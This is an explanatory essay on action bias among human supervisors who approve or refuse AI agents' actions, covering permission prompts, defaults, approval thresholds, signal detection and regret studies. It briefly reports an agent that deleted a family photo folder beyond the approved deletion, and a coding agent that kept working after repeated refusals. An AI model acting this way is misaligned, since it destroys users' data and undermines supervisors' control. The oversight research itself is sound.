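# Action bias in human supervisors deciding whether to let AI agents act

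## What a supervisor of an AI agent decides, and what counts as acting

Action bias is a preference for doing something over doing nothing when waiting has the better expected result. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and it now matters to people who use AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools to run commands on a computer, send email or buy things. Many agents stop and ask a person before they do something risky, and the person must then allow the action or hold it back.

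In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to tidy the desktop of his wife's computer. The agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. A folder with fifteen years of family photographs then disappeared. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the deletion bypassed the computer's trash folder, and Davidov recovered the pictures only because Apple's online storage keeps deleted files for thirty days. The story comes from Davidov's own account, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists it as an allegation.

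The story doesn't establish whether Davidov showed action bias. Temporary Office files are usually worthless, and agreeing to delete them is usually right. It is also unclear whether his permission covered the deletion that did the damage. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes a screenshot in which the agent said that a script it ran while reorganising the photographs had removed the photo folder instead of a separate folder that was supposed to be empty. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* lists a request for permission before any permanent deletion among the product's safeguards, but such a request protects only what the person understands it to cover. A bad outcome after a supervisor agrees is poor evidence of bias. Whether Davidov was biased depends on what he could know when he answered and what would have happened if he had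 not.

### The terms

Davidov was the supervisor, meaning the person who can approve, refuse, change or stop what an agent does. The supervisor is usually the agent's own user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their own users for approval, so the person who wants the job finished also checks it.

The question about the Office files was a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval during the agent's run in 15 of the 21 products they examined. One programming job in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set off dozens of permission prompts.

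In plan approval, the supervisor accepts or rejects a whole sequence of steps before the agent starts. Google's coding agent Jules, for example, presents a step-by-step description with its assumptions, and the user clicks to approve it. If Davidov had seen a plan to move the photographs, remove the old folder and clear out the Office files, he would have judged all three steps at once.

The default is what happens if the supervisor does nothing. For a prompt about deleting files, the default is normally that the files stay.

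Suppose a supervisor must decide whether to let an AI agent delete some old files, but cannot tell whether they matter. The files' owner will be home in an hour and can answer, and waiting until then does no harm. A supervisor who approves the deletion anyway, just to have dealt with it, shows action bias. In medicine, the same bias in testing and treatment is called commission bias, as when a doctor prescribes a drug for a complaint that would clear up by itself with less risk.

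Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and so to prefer not to act. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes the standard example, a vaccine experiment. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, then gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would have made the child safer, yet most answers fell well below 9, and the reluctant participants averaged about 5. A supervisor with the same bias would let a software fault destroy ten customer records rather than approve a repair likely to destroy six.

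The Decision Lab's *Why don't we pull the trolley lever?* says omission bias is in some ways the very opposite of action bias. The two push people in opposite directions, but action bias concerns expected results, while omission bias concerns how heavily people weigh harm they cause themselves. The same supervisor could therefore readily approve tidying jobs that ought to wait and hesitate to approve a repair that might hurt someone.

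### The supervisor's act and the agent's act

When a permission prompt appears, "acting" can mean that the supervisor does something, such as clicking, typing a refusal or interrupting, or that something changes in the world, such as files being deleted. Davidov acted by clicking yes, which allowed the deletion. Clicking no would also have been an act, but it would have kept the files. If he had left the prompt unanswered, he would have done nothing, and the files would also have stayed. A claim that a supervisor "prefers to act" has no clear meaning unless it specifies which kind of act it refers to.

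Psychologists faced this problem before AI agents existed. In most everyday choices, doing nothing keeps things as they are, so a preference for the status quo looks the same as a preference for inaction. In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the two with scenarios in which change would happen unless someone acted to prevent it. Participants still preferred inaction, even though it led to change.

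In one scenario, a manager is about to switch an investor's money to another fund and asks only whether the investor objects. Participants attributed the most regret to an investor who objected and then lost money. Ritov and Baron count preventing the switch as the action. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, summarise the same experiment but classify the objection as inaction, because no switch took place.

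Neither label is a mistake. Feldman and colleagues argue that what counts as action depends on a reference point, which may be past behaviour, other people's expectations or a preset option. People deciding whether to keep funding a failing project, for example, can see either continuing or stopping as the action. Feldman and colleagues cite an experiment in which defining one of these as the action made people more inclined to choose it. The experiment did not involve AI, but it gives some reason to think that the wording of a prompt could shift a supervisor's answer.

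For supervisors, the most usable reference point is the default, meaning what would happen if they did not respond. On this reading, they act when they change that outcome. Approving a deletion counts as acting, and so does halting a plan that was about to start. Refusing a deletion hardly counts, since the files stay where an unanswered prompt would have left them.

An agent can continue working after a refusal as well as after an approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should let people distinguish refusing one action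 from refusing the whole approach. Most current permission prompts don't make this distinction, so a supervisor's refusal may protect one file without determining what else the agent may do.

### What silence leads to

If acting means departing from the default, what counts as acting depends on the product, because defaults differ. Claude Code in its manual mode waits for the user to answer. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, waits thirty seconds for comments on its plan and then proceeds, unless the user has changed the setting. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if a Jules user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans have started in "auto mode", which lets the user watch and interrupt. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains,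 an automated check in this mode blocks risky actions and lets the rest through without a prompt.

| Arrangement | If the supervisor does nothing | How action bias would show itself |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks first (Claude Code in manual mode) | The action does not happen | Approving too much: saying yes where refusing or waiting would be better |
| The agent acts unless stopped (Devin's thirty seconds) | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | Stepping in too much: halting or rewriting sound plans |
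| The agent works freely but can be interrupted (Claude Code in auto mode) | The work continues | Stepping in too much: interrupting or redirecting work that was going well |

Action bias therefore leads a supervisor to approve too much when the agent asks first, and to interrupt too much when the agent acts unless stopped. Omission bias leads to the opposite errors. A supervisor who is reluctant to authorise a deletion will keep the files safe under a permission prompt, but the same reluctance will let a bad plan run when Devin's countdown ends. Ritov and Baron's result suggests this pattern, though it comes from hypothetical choices that did not involve agents.

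When an agent asks before acting, a supervisor might approve too much either because they like to be involved or because they like things to get done. If the agent instead acts unless stopped, the supervisor who likes to be involved will keep objecting, while the one who likes things to get done will let it proceed. Only the first has an action bias as the table defines it, so a high approval rate under permission prompts doesn't show whether a supervisor has one.

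Not responding may also have a result the supervisor doesn't expect. When Claude Code runs unattended in its manual mode, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a request to switch to another working mode expires after fifteen seconds. If the user is in another window at the time, the agent receives a rejection even though the user didn't make one, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. Anyone who studies supervisors through usage logs has to first remove these automatic rejections, along with the automatic approvals from Jules's timer, because no person made those decisions.

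*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) divides oversight differently, into approval before an action, review afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent works alone until some sign of risk makes it stop and ask. Escalation moves a supervisor from the bottom row of the table to the top row in the middle of a job. Auto mode can do this too, by going back to asking after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies autonomy by the user's role. At its most autonomous level, the user is an observer with a log and an emergency off switch. An observer can act only by stopping everything, so a needless intervention is very disruptive.

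### Three explanations for the same click

If a supervisor approves a deletion they should have refused, action bias would explain the mistake, but so would two better-known failings, approval fatigue and automation bias. Approval fatigue develops as permission prompts repeat; Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The agent's request suggests that the files can be deleted, and the supervisor may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. When the agent asks first, all three lead to the same click on "approve", so telling them apart requires looking at how the clicks vary.

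Fatigue should be slight at the first prompt, grow as prompts accumulate and ease after a break. Mitchell and colleagues propose signs that an employer could track: review time falls while the approval rate holds steady, the reviewer disagrees with the agent less often, and the reviewer stops asking for more information even when the stakes rise. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows part of this pattern. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This decline looks like fatigue. But testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session, which does not look like fatigue unless they arrived with a habit of approving. Automation bias, action bias or failure to recognise a dangerous command might also explain the high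 early approval rate, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking anything oneself. A supervisor shows it if they would delete a set of files when the agent advises deleting them, but keep the same files when it advises keeping them. This can happen at the first prompt of the day. It can also lead a supervisor to refuse a harmless command because a faulty warning tool flagged it.

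Action bias should persist even when the supervisor is rested and sees no recommendation. It can also affect careful supervisors, who might read the whole command, have doubts, and still prefer settling the matter to waiting for the owner of the files. The best way to detect it is to have the same person supervise comparable actions under two defaults, one in which the agent asks first and one in which it acts unless stopped. Fatigue and automation bias both predict too many approvals when the agent asks first and too few objections when it acts unless stopped. Action bias predicts too many approvals in the first case and too many objections in the second.

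A test like this works only if somebody knows the right answers. Supervisors may disagree with an agent less often simply because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Detecting action bias would also require planting actions known to be good, to see whether the reviewer needlessly stops them.

Supervisors' explanations of their approvals are not enough to establish action bias. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a formative study of twelve users, who could describe lapses in their oversight but did not necessarily notice them as they happened. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. These answers are relevant to fatigue and habit, but they do not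 measure action bias, because nobody compared the approvals with what would have happened if the supervisors had waited. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. For a person in that position, waiting would delay the work, and approving quickly may even be the right decision.

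## How to tell a bias from a sensible preference for acting

Whether a quick approval is right depends on what it could gain, what it could lose, and how likely the action is to do what the user wanted without causing damage. With rough estimates of all three, a supervisor can compare the expected results of approving and waiting. Frequent approvals point to action bias only when waiting has the better expected result.

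### The approval threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is sound. Compared with not acting, a sound action gains G and an unsound one loses L. The expected result of approving is pG − (1 − p)L, and the expected result of refusing is zero. Approving is therefore better when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of what look like leftover files. If they are leftovers, the deletion saves the supervisor 10 minutes of tidying. If they aren't, somebody will spend 1,200 minutes (20 hours) rebuilding them. The threshold is 1,200 / 1,210, or 99.2%. Approving at 98% confidence therefore loses about 14 minutes on average, even though the supervisor may feel sure enough to approve.

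The threshold is the same whether the agent needs approval to act or acts unless stopped. In the second case, stopping the agent avoids the loss L with probability 1 − p and gives up the gain G with probability p, so stopping is right when p is below L / (L + G). A supervisor who cared only about results would therefore allow the same actions in both cases.

Medicine uses the same formula for the "therapeutic threshold", which Pauker and Kassirer first described in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. This threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating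 one who does not. This equals H / (H + B), the formula for the approval threshold.

Thresholds for acting vary widely in medicine for the same reason that they vary for supervisors. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. A doctor who gives malaria treatment to a patient who probably doesn't have the disease is not showing commission bias, since waiting could be worse.

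Doctors' choices often differ from the model's thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the original model left out how patients themselves weigh harm against benefit, and they add a multiplier for this. In the deletion example, a supervisor who minds a lost hour of rebuilding twice as much as a lost hour of tidying has a threshold of 99.6% instead of 99.2%. A researcher who chose the multiplier after seeing a decision could justify almost any decision, so researchers should ask supervisors about their priorities before showing them any prompts.

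Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. A supervisor could make this mistake by counting only disastrous deletions as "unsound", then using the average harm from all bad deletions as L. If only disasters count as unsound, L has to be the average harm from a disaster.

### Checking first

Supervisors can usually do more than say yes or no. They can open the folder, read the script or ask the agent what it found. Suppose such a check costs k, catches a share d of unsound actions, and leads the supervisor to refuse a share f of sound ones by mistake. Compared with approving at once, checking saves L whenever it catches an unsound action and gives up G whenever it stops a sound one. It pays when:

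(1 − p) · d · L > k + p · f · G

In the deletion example, suppose a check takes 2 minutes, catches 80% of unsound deletions and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones. At p = 0.995, checking prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,200 = 4.8 minutes and takes about 2.5 minutes, including the expected delay from wrongly stopping sound deletions, so the supervisor should check. At p = 0.999, the expected loss prevented falls to 0.96 minutes while the time taken stays at about 2.5, so the supervisor should approve without checking.

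The inequality compares checking only with approving at once. At lower probabilities, the relevant alternative to checking is refusing, which has a result of zero. The table shows the expected minutes gained or lost from each choice.

| Probability that the deletion is sound | Approve at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | −38.4 | −2.5 | Refuse |
| 99% | −2.1 | +5.0 | Check |
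| 99.5% | +4.0 | +6.3 | Check |
| 99.9% | +8.8 | +7.3 | Approve |

With these figures, refusing is best below about 97.0%, approving at once is best above about 99.7%, and checking is best in between. Pauker and Kassirer derived a corresponding pair of limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below their "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above their "test-treatment" threshold.

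So a supervisor who approves without reading may be behaving sensibly. At 99.9%, the 2-minute check takes more time than it saves on average, even though an unsound deletion would waste twenty hours. At 99.5%, skipping the check loses about 2 minutes on average, though approving is still better than refusing.

Checking a request takes time, and it can also make a supervisor less careful with later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an automated guard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. In the second case, the reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth approval and approves a malicious action. This is a thought experiment, and the paper's results come from modelling, not from a study of reviewers. Still, if checking does have this effect, k should include it, and a supervisor who saves their attention for dangerous requests may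 be right to approve the others without a careful check.

Automated checks make checking worthwhile in more cases because they take so little of the supervisor's time. When Anthropic tested the check behind auto mode, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (f = 0.004) and caught 83% of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised (d = 0.83). At those rates, checking the deletion is worthwhile even at p = 0.999, if the check takes less than about a minute. The figure for d is rough because Anthropic tested only 52 unauthorised actions.

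In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) make a similar calculation for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. A correct repair counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question counts as a loss of 3. With these values, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. The cut-off rises to 82% if the loss from asking is 1 unit and falls to 24% if it is 6. If it is 10, the robot should never ask.

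Pathak and Krishna then gave AI models this choice and varied the price of a question fourfold, but how often the models asked did not follow the price. Researchers could run the same test on human supervisors by showing them similar requests to delete files, some with a backup and some without. If a supervisor approved both kinds equally often, even though the consequences put them on opposite sides of the threshold, some of those decisions would have to be wrong. The test would show that the supervisor was not weighing the consequences, but not why.

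### Reversibility and the value of waiting

An action that is easy to undo has a small L. Edits to a project's files are usually easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions. If undoing a bad edit takes 5 minutes and a good edit saves 10, the threshold is only 33%, so a supervisor may sensibly approve edits that will probably need undoing. But nobody can undo a leak of source code. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, Anthropic rates such a leak 10 and overwriting a scratch file 0.

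Many actions fall between these because they can be undone only for a while. Davidov recovered his family's photographs because he noticed the loss within thirty days. Suppose a backup would cut the repair of a bad deletion from 1,200 minutes to 30, but there is a 10% chance that nobody notices the deletion before the backup expires. The expected loss is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 1,200, or 147 minutes, and the threshold drops from 99.2% to 93.6%. Unnoticed deletions account for 120 of those 147 minutes, so a supervisor who approves because "there's a backup" should know how long the backup lasts.

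*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. The threshold supports this, because a supervisor who demands the same certainty for every request will be too strict with edits or too lax with deletions.

Refusing is usually easier to reverse than approving, since the agent can ask again, so waiting is valuable when better information is on its way. The supervisor in the earlier example could wait an hour for the owner of the files. If the owner's answer is certain to be right, waiting stops every unsound deletion and no sound ones, and its only drawback is the delay. At p = 0.995, waiting is better than approving at once if the delay does less harm than losing 6 minutes of the supervisor's time. An hour's delay may do no harm if the supervisor spends it on other work.

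In this case approving would be a mistake even though p is above the approval threshold. The threshold compares approving with never deleting the files, but the supervisor's best alternative is to decide an hour later, which has a better expected result than approving now. Action bias is easy to miss here because approving can look sensible when the option to wait is left out.

Waiting can also do more harm than acting. Pathak and Krishna point out that the delay caused by a question may determine whether a robot can still recover from its failure. In medicine, the threshold for treatment falls as a patient gets sicker, because withholding treatment becomes more dangerous. Suppose a company's website is down and an agent asks to restart the server. If a successful restart prevents 300 minutes of lost business and a failed one adds 1,200 minutes of repair, the threshold for approval is an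 80% chance of success. A supervisor is therefore right to approve the restart at 85%, even though approving at 85% would be reckless for the folder of old files.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The threshold applies to single decisions. Judging a supervisor takes many decisions and two separate measures, one of how well they tell unsafe actions from safe ones and one of how far they lean towards one answer when they are unsure. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for errors in the output of AI systems.

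If refusing counts as reporting a danger, each answer to a permission prompt has one of four outcomes.

| | Supervisor refuses | Supervisor approves |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Hit | Miss |
| Safe action | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing here because the supervisor rejects the idea that there is a danger, and so approves the action.

Let H be the share of unsafe actions that the supervisor refuses and F the share of safe actions that they refuse. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

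d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor cannot tell unsafe actions from safe ones. c is positive when the supervisor leans towards approving and negative when they lean towards refusing.

An invented reviewer answers 1,040 prompts, 40 of which are for unsafe actions. She refuses 20 of the unsafe actions (H = 0.50) and 20 of the 1,000 safe ones (F = 0.02). The z values of H and F are 0 and −2.05, so her d′ is 2.05 and her c is +1.03. She can tell unsafe actions from safe ones fairly well, but she approves unless the danger is quite plain.

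Her 96% approval rate would hide all of this. A reviewer who refused 40 prompts at random would have the same rate but stop only one or two of the unsafe actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point about memory tests. Someone who sees only faces they have studied and answers "yes" to every one may have a perfect memory or none at all, and the tester can't tell which without also showing them new faces. Similarly, nobody can measure a supervisor's sensitivity from safe prompts alone.

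Separating d′ from c also helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion moves rather than because they get worse at seeing faults. If supervisors are similar, teaching them to recognise dangerous commands would do little for those who already recognise such commands and approve them anyway.

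A lean towards approving need not be an error. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, add up the value of the four outcomes, weighting each by how often it occurs. The best criterion is the one that makes this total as large as possible. It depends on the base rate, here the share of actions that are unsafe, as well as on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. For a supervisor, their formula leads to:

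best c = ln(R · G / L) / d′

Here R is the number of safe actions for each unsafe one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The invented reviewer sees 25 safe actions for each unsafe one and loses 10 minutes each time she refuses a safe one. Her best criterion then depends on how much harm an unsafe action does.

| Cost of approving an unsafe action | Best c for this reviewer | Approval rate at that c |
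|---|---|---|
| 1,200 minutes | −0.76 | 58% |
| 30 minutes | +1.03 | 96% |
| 10 minutes | +1.57 | 98% |

If an unsafe action wastes 30 minutes, her approvals are about right. If it wastes 1,200 minutes, she approves far too much and should refuse whenever she has a modest doubt. If it wastes only 10 minutes, she refuses slightly too often. Her answers are the same in all three cases. An approval rate of 58% would make an agent tiresome to use, which is one reason to check doubtful actions instead of refusing them.

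These calculations assume that the supervisor's impressions of safe and unsafe actions follow normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers. The formulas also fail for a supervisor who never refuses anything, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of safe actions and to the number of unsafe actions.

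Someone also has to decide which actions were unsafe. Langer and colleagues observe that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Supervisors of agents face a similar difficulty, because whether a deletion is sound can depend on whether the user asked for it. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated check had let through and found that the check had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it.

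Action bias, fatigue and automation bias can each make a supervisor's criterion (c) too lenient, so even a clearly lenient criterion isn't enough to establish action bias. Distinguishing action bias from the other two also requires comparing c with its best value under each of the two defaults.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them do so by reflex, though it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of the requested actions were unsafe and users refused exactly those, a 97% approval rate would be exactly right. If only one in a thousand were unsafe, users would be refusing at least 29 safe actions in every thousand, and the rate might be too low. If one in ten were unsafe, users would be approving at least 7 unsafe actions in every hundred requests. Some of those approvals could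 still be reasonable if the actions were easy to undo and checking them took longer than repairing the damage. The approval rate is evidence of bias only when combined with estimates of how many requests were unsafe and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

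## Regret, norms and blame: when people prefer to act and when they hold back

A supervisor who knows the approval threshold can still fail to follow it because they also worry about how they will feel, and what others will say, if the decision turns out badly. Psychologists have studied these worries mainly with short written scenarios about investors, coaches and patients. Most participants judged how somebody else would feel, and none supervised an AI agent, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about action bias in supervisors.

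### The two investors

In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul owns shares in company A and considers switching to company B, but decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both then learn that they would be $1,200 better off if they had done the opposite. They hold the same shares and have missed the same gain, yet most people expect George to feel more regret. *What is normal?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the original figure as 92% of 138 participants.

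Kahneman and Tversky thought George can easily picture himself leaving his shares alone, while Paul has more trouble picturing a switch he never made. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, built a general account on this idea. People compare what happened with the alternatives that come to mind, and after something unusual, the usual course comes to mind easily. A bad result therefore hurts more when it follows a departure from what is normal. George regrets his switch because switching was less normal than keeping his shares. If switching had been the norm, Paul should feel more regret than George.

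Kahneman and Miller also asked about two drivers. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, Mr Smith often does, and each gives a lift to a man who robs him. Of 138 participants, 88% expected Jones, who had broken his own habit, to feel more regret. But 77% expected other people to criticise Smith more severely, whose habit others think unwise. Both drivers acted, so the difference between acting and not acting cannot explain these answers. Similarly, a supervisor who routinely approves deletions without reading them might regret a bad one less than a careful colleague who made a single exception, but still be blamed more.

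These results have held up fairly well. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a successful replication, with 684 participants, of the work on exceptions and routines. Several teams have also repeated the investor experiment and found the same result.

George's switch, though, reverses a choice he made earlier. *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action* (Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub, 2023) compared this kind of action with starting something new. In one version of its scenarios, the characters already owned shares, had a job or were taking a course, and had to decide whether to change. In the other, they had none of these and had to decide whether to begin. Participants expected more regret from acting than from not acting, by 0.58 standard deviations, when acting meant a change. When it meant a beginning, the difference was 0.16,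 small enough to be chance. Each group had only about 40 people, and the two versions differed clearly for jobs and courses but not for investments, the subject of the original experiment.

A supervisor who halts an agent they started reverses their own choice, while one who approves a new request usually doesn't. If the result also holds for these supervisors, fear of regret would discourage halting more than approving.

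### When a bad result calls for action

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, noticed that the investors have no earlier success or failure to respond to, so George has no reason to switch. In ordinary life, people often decide just after a success or a failure, and a failure gives them a reason to act.

They tested this on Dutch students with a story about two football coaches. Some students read that both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, some read that both had won it 4–0, and some read nothing about it. In the story, one coach fields three new players on Sunday, the other keeps his team as it was, and both lose 3–0. The students said which coach would feel more regret.

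In a second experiment, 75 students also rated each coach's responsibility for the defeat from 1 to 7. The table shows those ratings beside the regret answers, which combine three experiments with 130 people for each kind of previous result.

| Previous match | Expected more regret from the coach who changed his team | Responsibility of the coach who changed | Responsibility of the coach who did not |
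|---|---|---|---|
| Won 4–0 | 91% | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost 4–0 | 31% | 3.2 | 5.2 |

After a defeat, most people thought the coach who did nothing would feel worse. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who tried and failed can at least say they tried. They also think responsibility explains the pattern, because once they accounted for the responsibility ratings, the previous result no longer helped predict regret.

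The middle row doesn't fit this explanation very well. With no previous match, the students held the two coaches equally responsible but still expected the one who changed his team to feel more regret. Responsibility may explain why an earlier defeat reverses the pattern, but it doesn't seem to explain why people regret action more in the first place.

The defeat also has to be informative about the team's own players, and an amateur team learns little about them from losing to professionals. In a third experiment, both coaches ran amateur teams, and half of the 100 participants read that the earlier loss had been to professionals. After a loss to another amateur team, 38 of 50 participants expected more regret from the coach who changed nothing, compared with 27 of 50 after a loss to professionals.

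So the participants did not favour action after every failure. Changing a team that has just lost 4–0 to an equally strong opponent may be good coaching, and the scenarios include no information about which choice gave the better chance of winning. Regret over inaction causes action bias only when it leads people to act even though waiting was likely to work better.

How a supervisor responds to a bad result depends largely on whether they had approved or refused the agent's action. A supervisor who refused a restart and left a website down all night has an obvious reason to approve the next one, while a supervisor who approved a deletion and lost a customer's records has an obvious reason to refuse. Based on the coaches' example, we would therefore expect more approvals after waiting caused harm and fewer after an approval did. A log that records only "previous outcome: bad" would not distinguish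 the two cases.

### What other people expect

A defeat can make action seem normal. In *Norm theory and the action-effect*, Feldman and Albarracín instead varied what the people around the decision-maker valued. They made Paul and George stock traders at a company that prized either caution or action, or that was not described. When the company prized caution, 88% of participants expected more regret from George, who switched, compared with 72% when it was not described and 56% when it prized action. In a second experiment, the norm came from the traders' colleagues, whose unofficial motto was either "go for it!" or "if it isn't broken, don't fix it!". The figures were 87% with cautious colleagues, 71% with no description and 48% with eager ones.

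The 48% in the second experiment is an even split, though Feldman and Albarracín describe the result as a reversal. A third experiment asked people to imagine living in a passive or an active society and losing money themselves. In the passive society, they expected much more regret from switching than from staying, by 1.89 standard deviations. In the active society, they expected more regret from staying, but the difference was only 0.43 standard deviations and could have been chance. An active culture seems to reduce regret about acting more than it increases regret about doing nothing.

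Fear of disapproval may not fully explain how people respond in these scenarios. In the fourth experiment, with 329 participants, Paul and George were cousins whose family would learn how their investments turned out but never whether they had switched. The family's attitude still affected how much regret people expected. Supervisors may therefore still be influenced by their office's view of what a good supervisor does, even if their employer tells them that nobody will see their individual decisions.

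These experiments also complicate the idea that regret follows responsibility. In the version with colleagues, the company's culture changed the regret people expected without measurably changing whom they held responsible. Most people (77%) thought the trader who switched was more responsible for his loss. Whether he had chosen to switch or had tossed a coin made no significant difference.

Feldman later combined the different kinds of normality. In the last of four experiments, 403 Americans read about two coaches. The scenario varied whether their society valued action, whether both coaches usually changed their teams, and whether they had just lost. When all three favoured action, people expected more regret from the coach who kept his team. Their average answer was 2.08 on a scale where 3.5 was neutral. Across the four experiments, social norms shifted the answers by about 0.75 standard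 deviations, past habits by 0.65 and the previous result by 0.59.

The effects were mostly additive, and the clearest reversals came when at least two of these conditions favoured action. The order of the conditions by strength was less consistent. Feldman predicted from the first three experiments that past habits would matter least in the last one, but they mattered most. None of the conditions had much effect on how much joy people expected when the team won.

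### How regret could move a decision

These feelings could change whether a supervisor approves the restart in the earlier example. A successful restart saved 300 minutes and a failed one lost 1,200, so the approval threshold was 80%. Suppose the site also went down yesterday while the supervisor waited, and they would now give up 300 minutes of the company's time to avoid the regret of waiting again when a restart would have worked. To them, a successful restart is now worth 600 minutes, so the threshold falls to 1,200 / 1,800, or 67%. They will approve a restart with a 70% chance of success, although the company loses 150 minutes on average at that probability.

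Suppose instead that they dread the blame for a failed restart as much as another 600 minutes of repair. The threshold rises to 1,800 / 2,100, or about 86%. They will then refuse a restart with an 83% chance of success, and the company gives up an average gain of 45 minutes.

The approval at 70% is a bias from the company's point of view, since refusing had the better expected result, but it may not be one from the supervisor's, because avoiding regret is worth something to them. The report's definition of bias therefore depends on whose results count. When a person supervises an agent for an employer or a client, it is usually the employer's or client's results that count. Someone using an agent to tidy their own files has more right to count their own regret.

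The example assumes that people foresee regret and let it guide them, which the investor and coach experiments do not test. Some evidence comes from health research cited by Sepehrinia and colleagues, in which people expected more regret from failing to protect their health, for instance by skipping a vaccination, than from protecting it. Expected regret about not acting also predicted their behavior better than expected regret about acting. People who expect regret may differ in other ways that explain their behavior.

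Regret may also change with time. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in the 1990s that people regret their actions more in the short run, but regret what they didn't do more when they look back over years. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one later attempt, in which three studies supported the original pattern with weaker effects and a fourth failed to find it. According to Sepehrinia and colleagues, the fourth study was the one that asked people to recall real decisions from their own lives instead of judging scenarios. This is a reason to be cautious about the scenario experiments. In some of them, including the original one about the investors, participants also learn exactly what would have happened otherwise, whereas a supervisor who refuses a deletion seldom finds out whether it would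 have been harmless.

### Why people hold back

Regret over action gives people a reason to leave things alone, and so does omission bias. For example, people tend to think lying is worse than withholding the truth, even when both mislead the other person equally.

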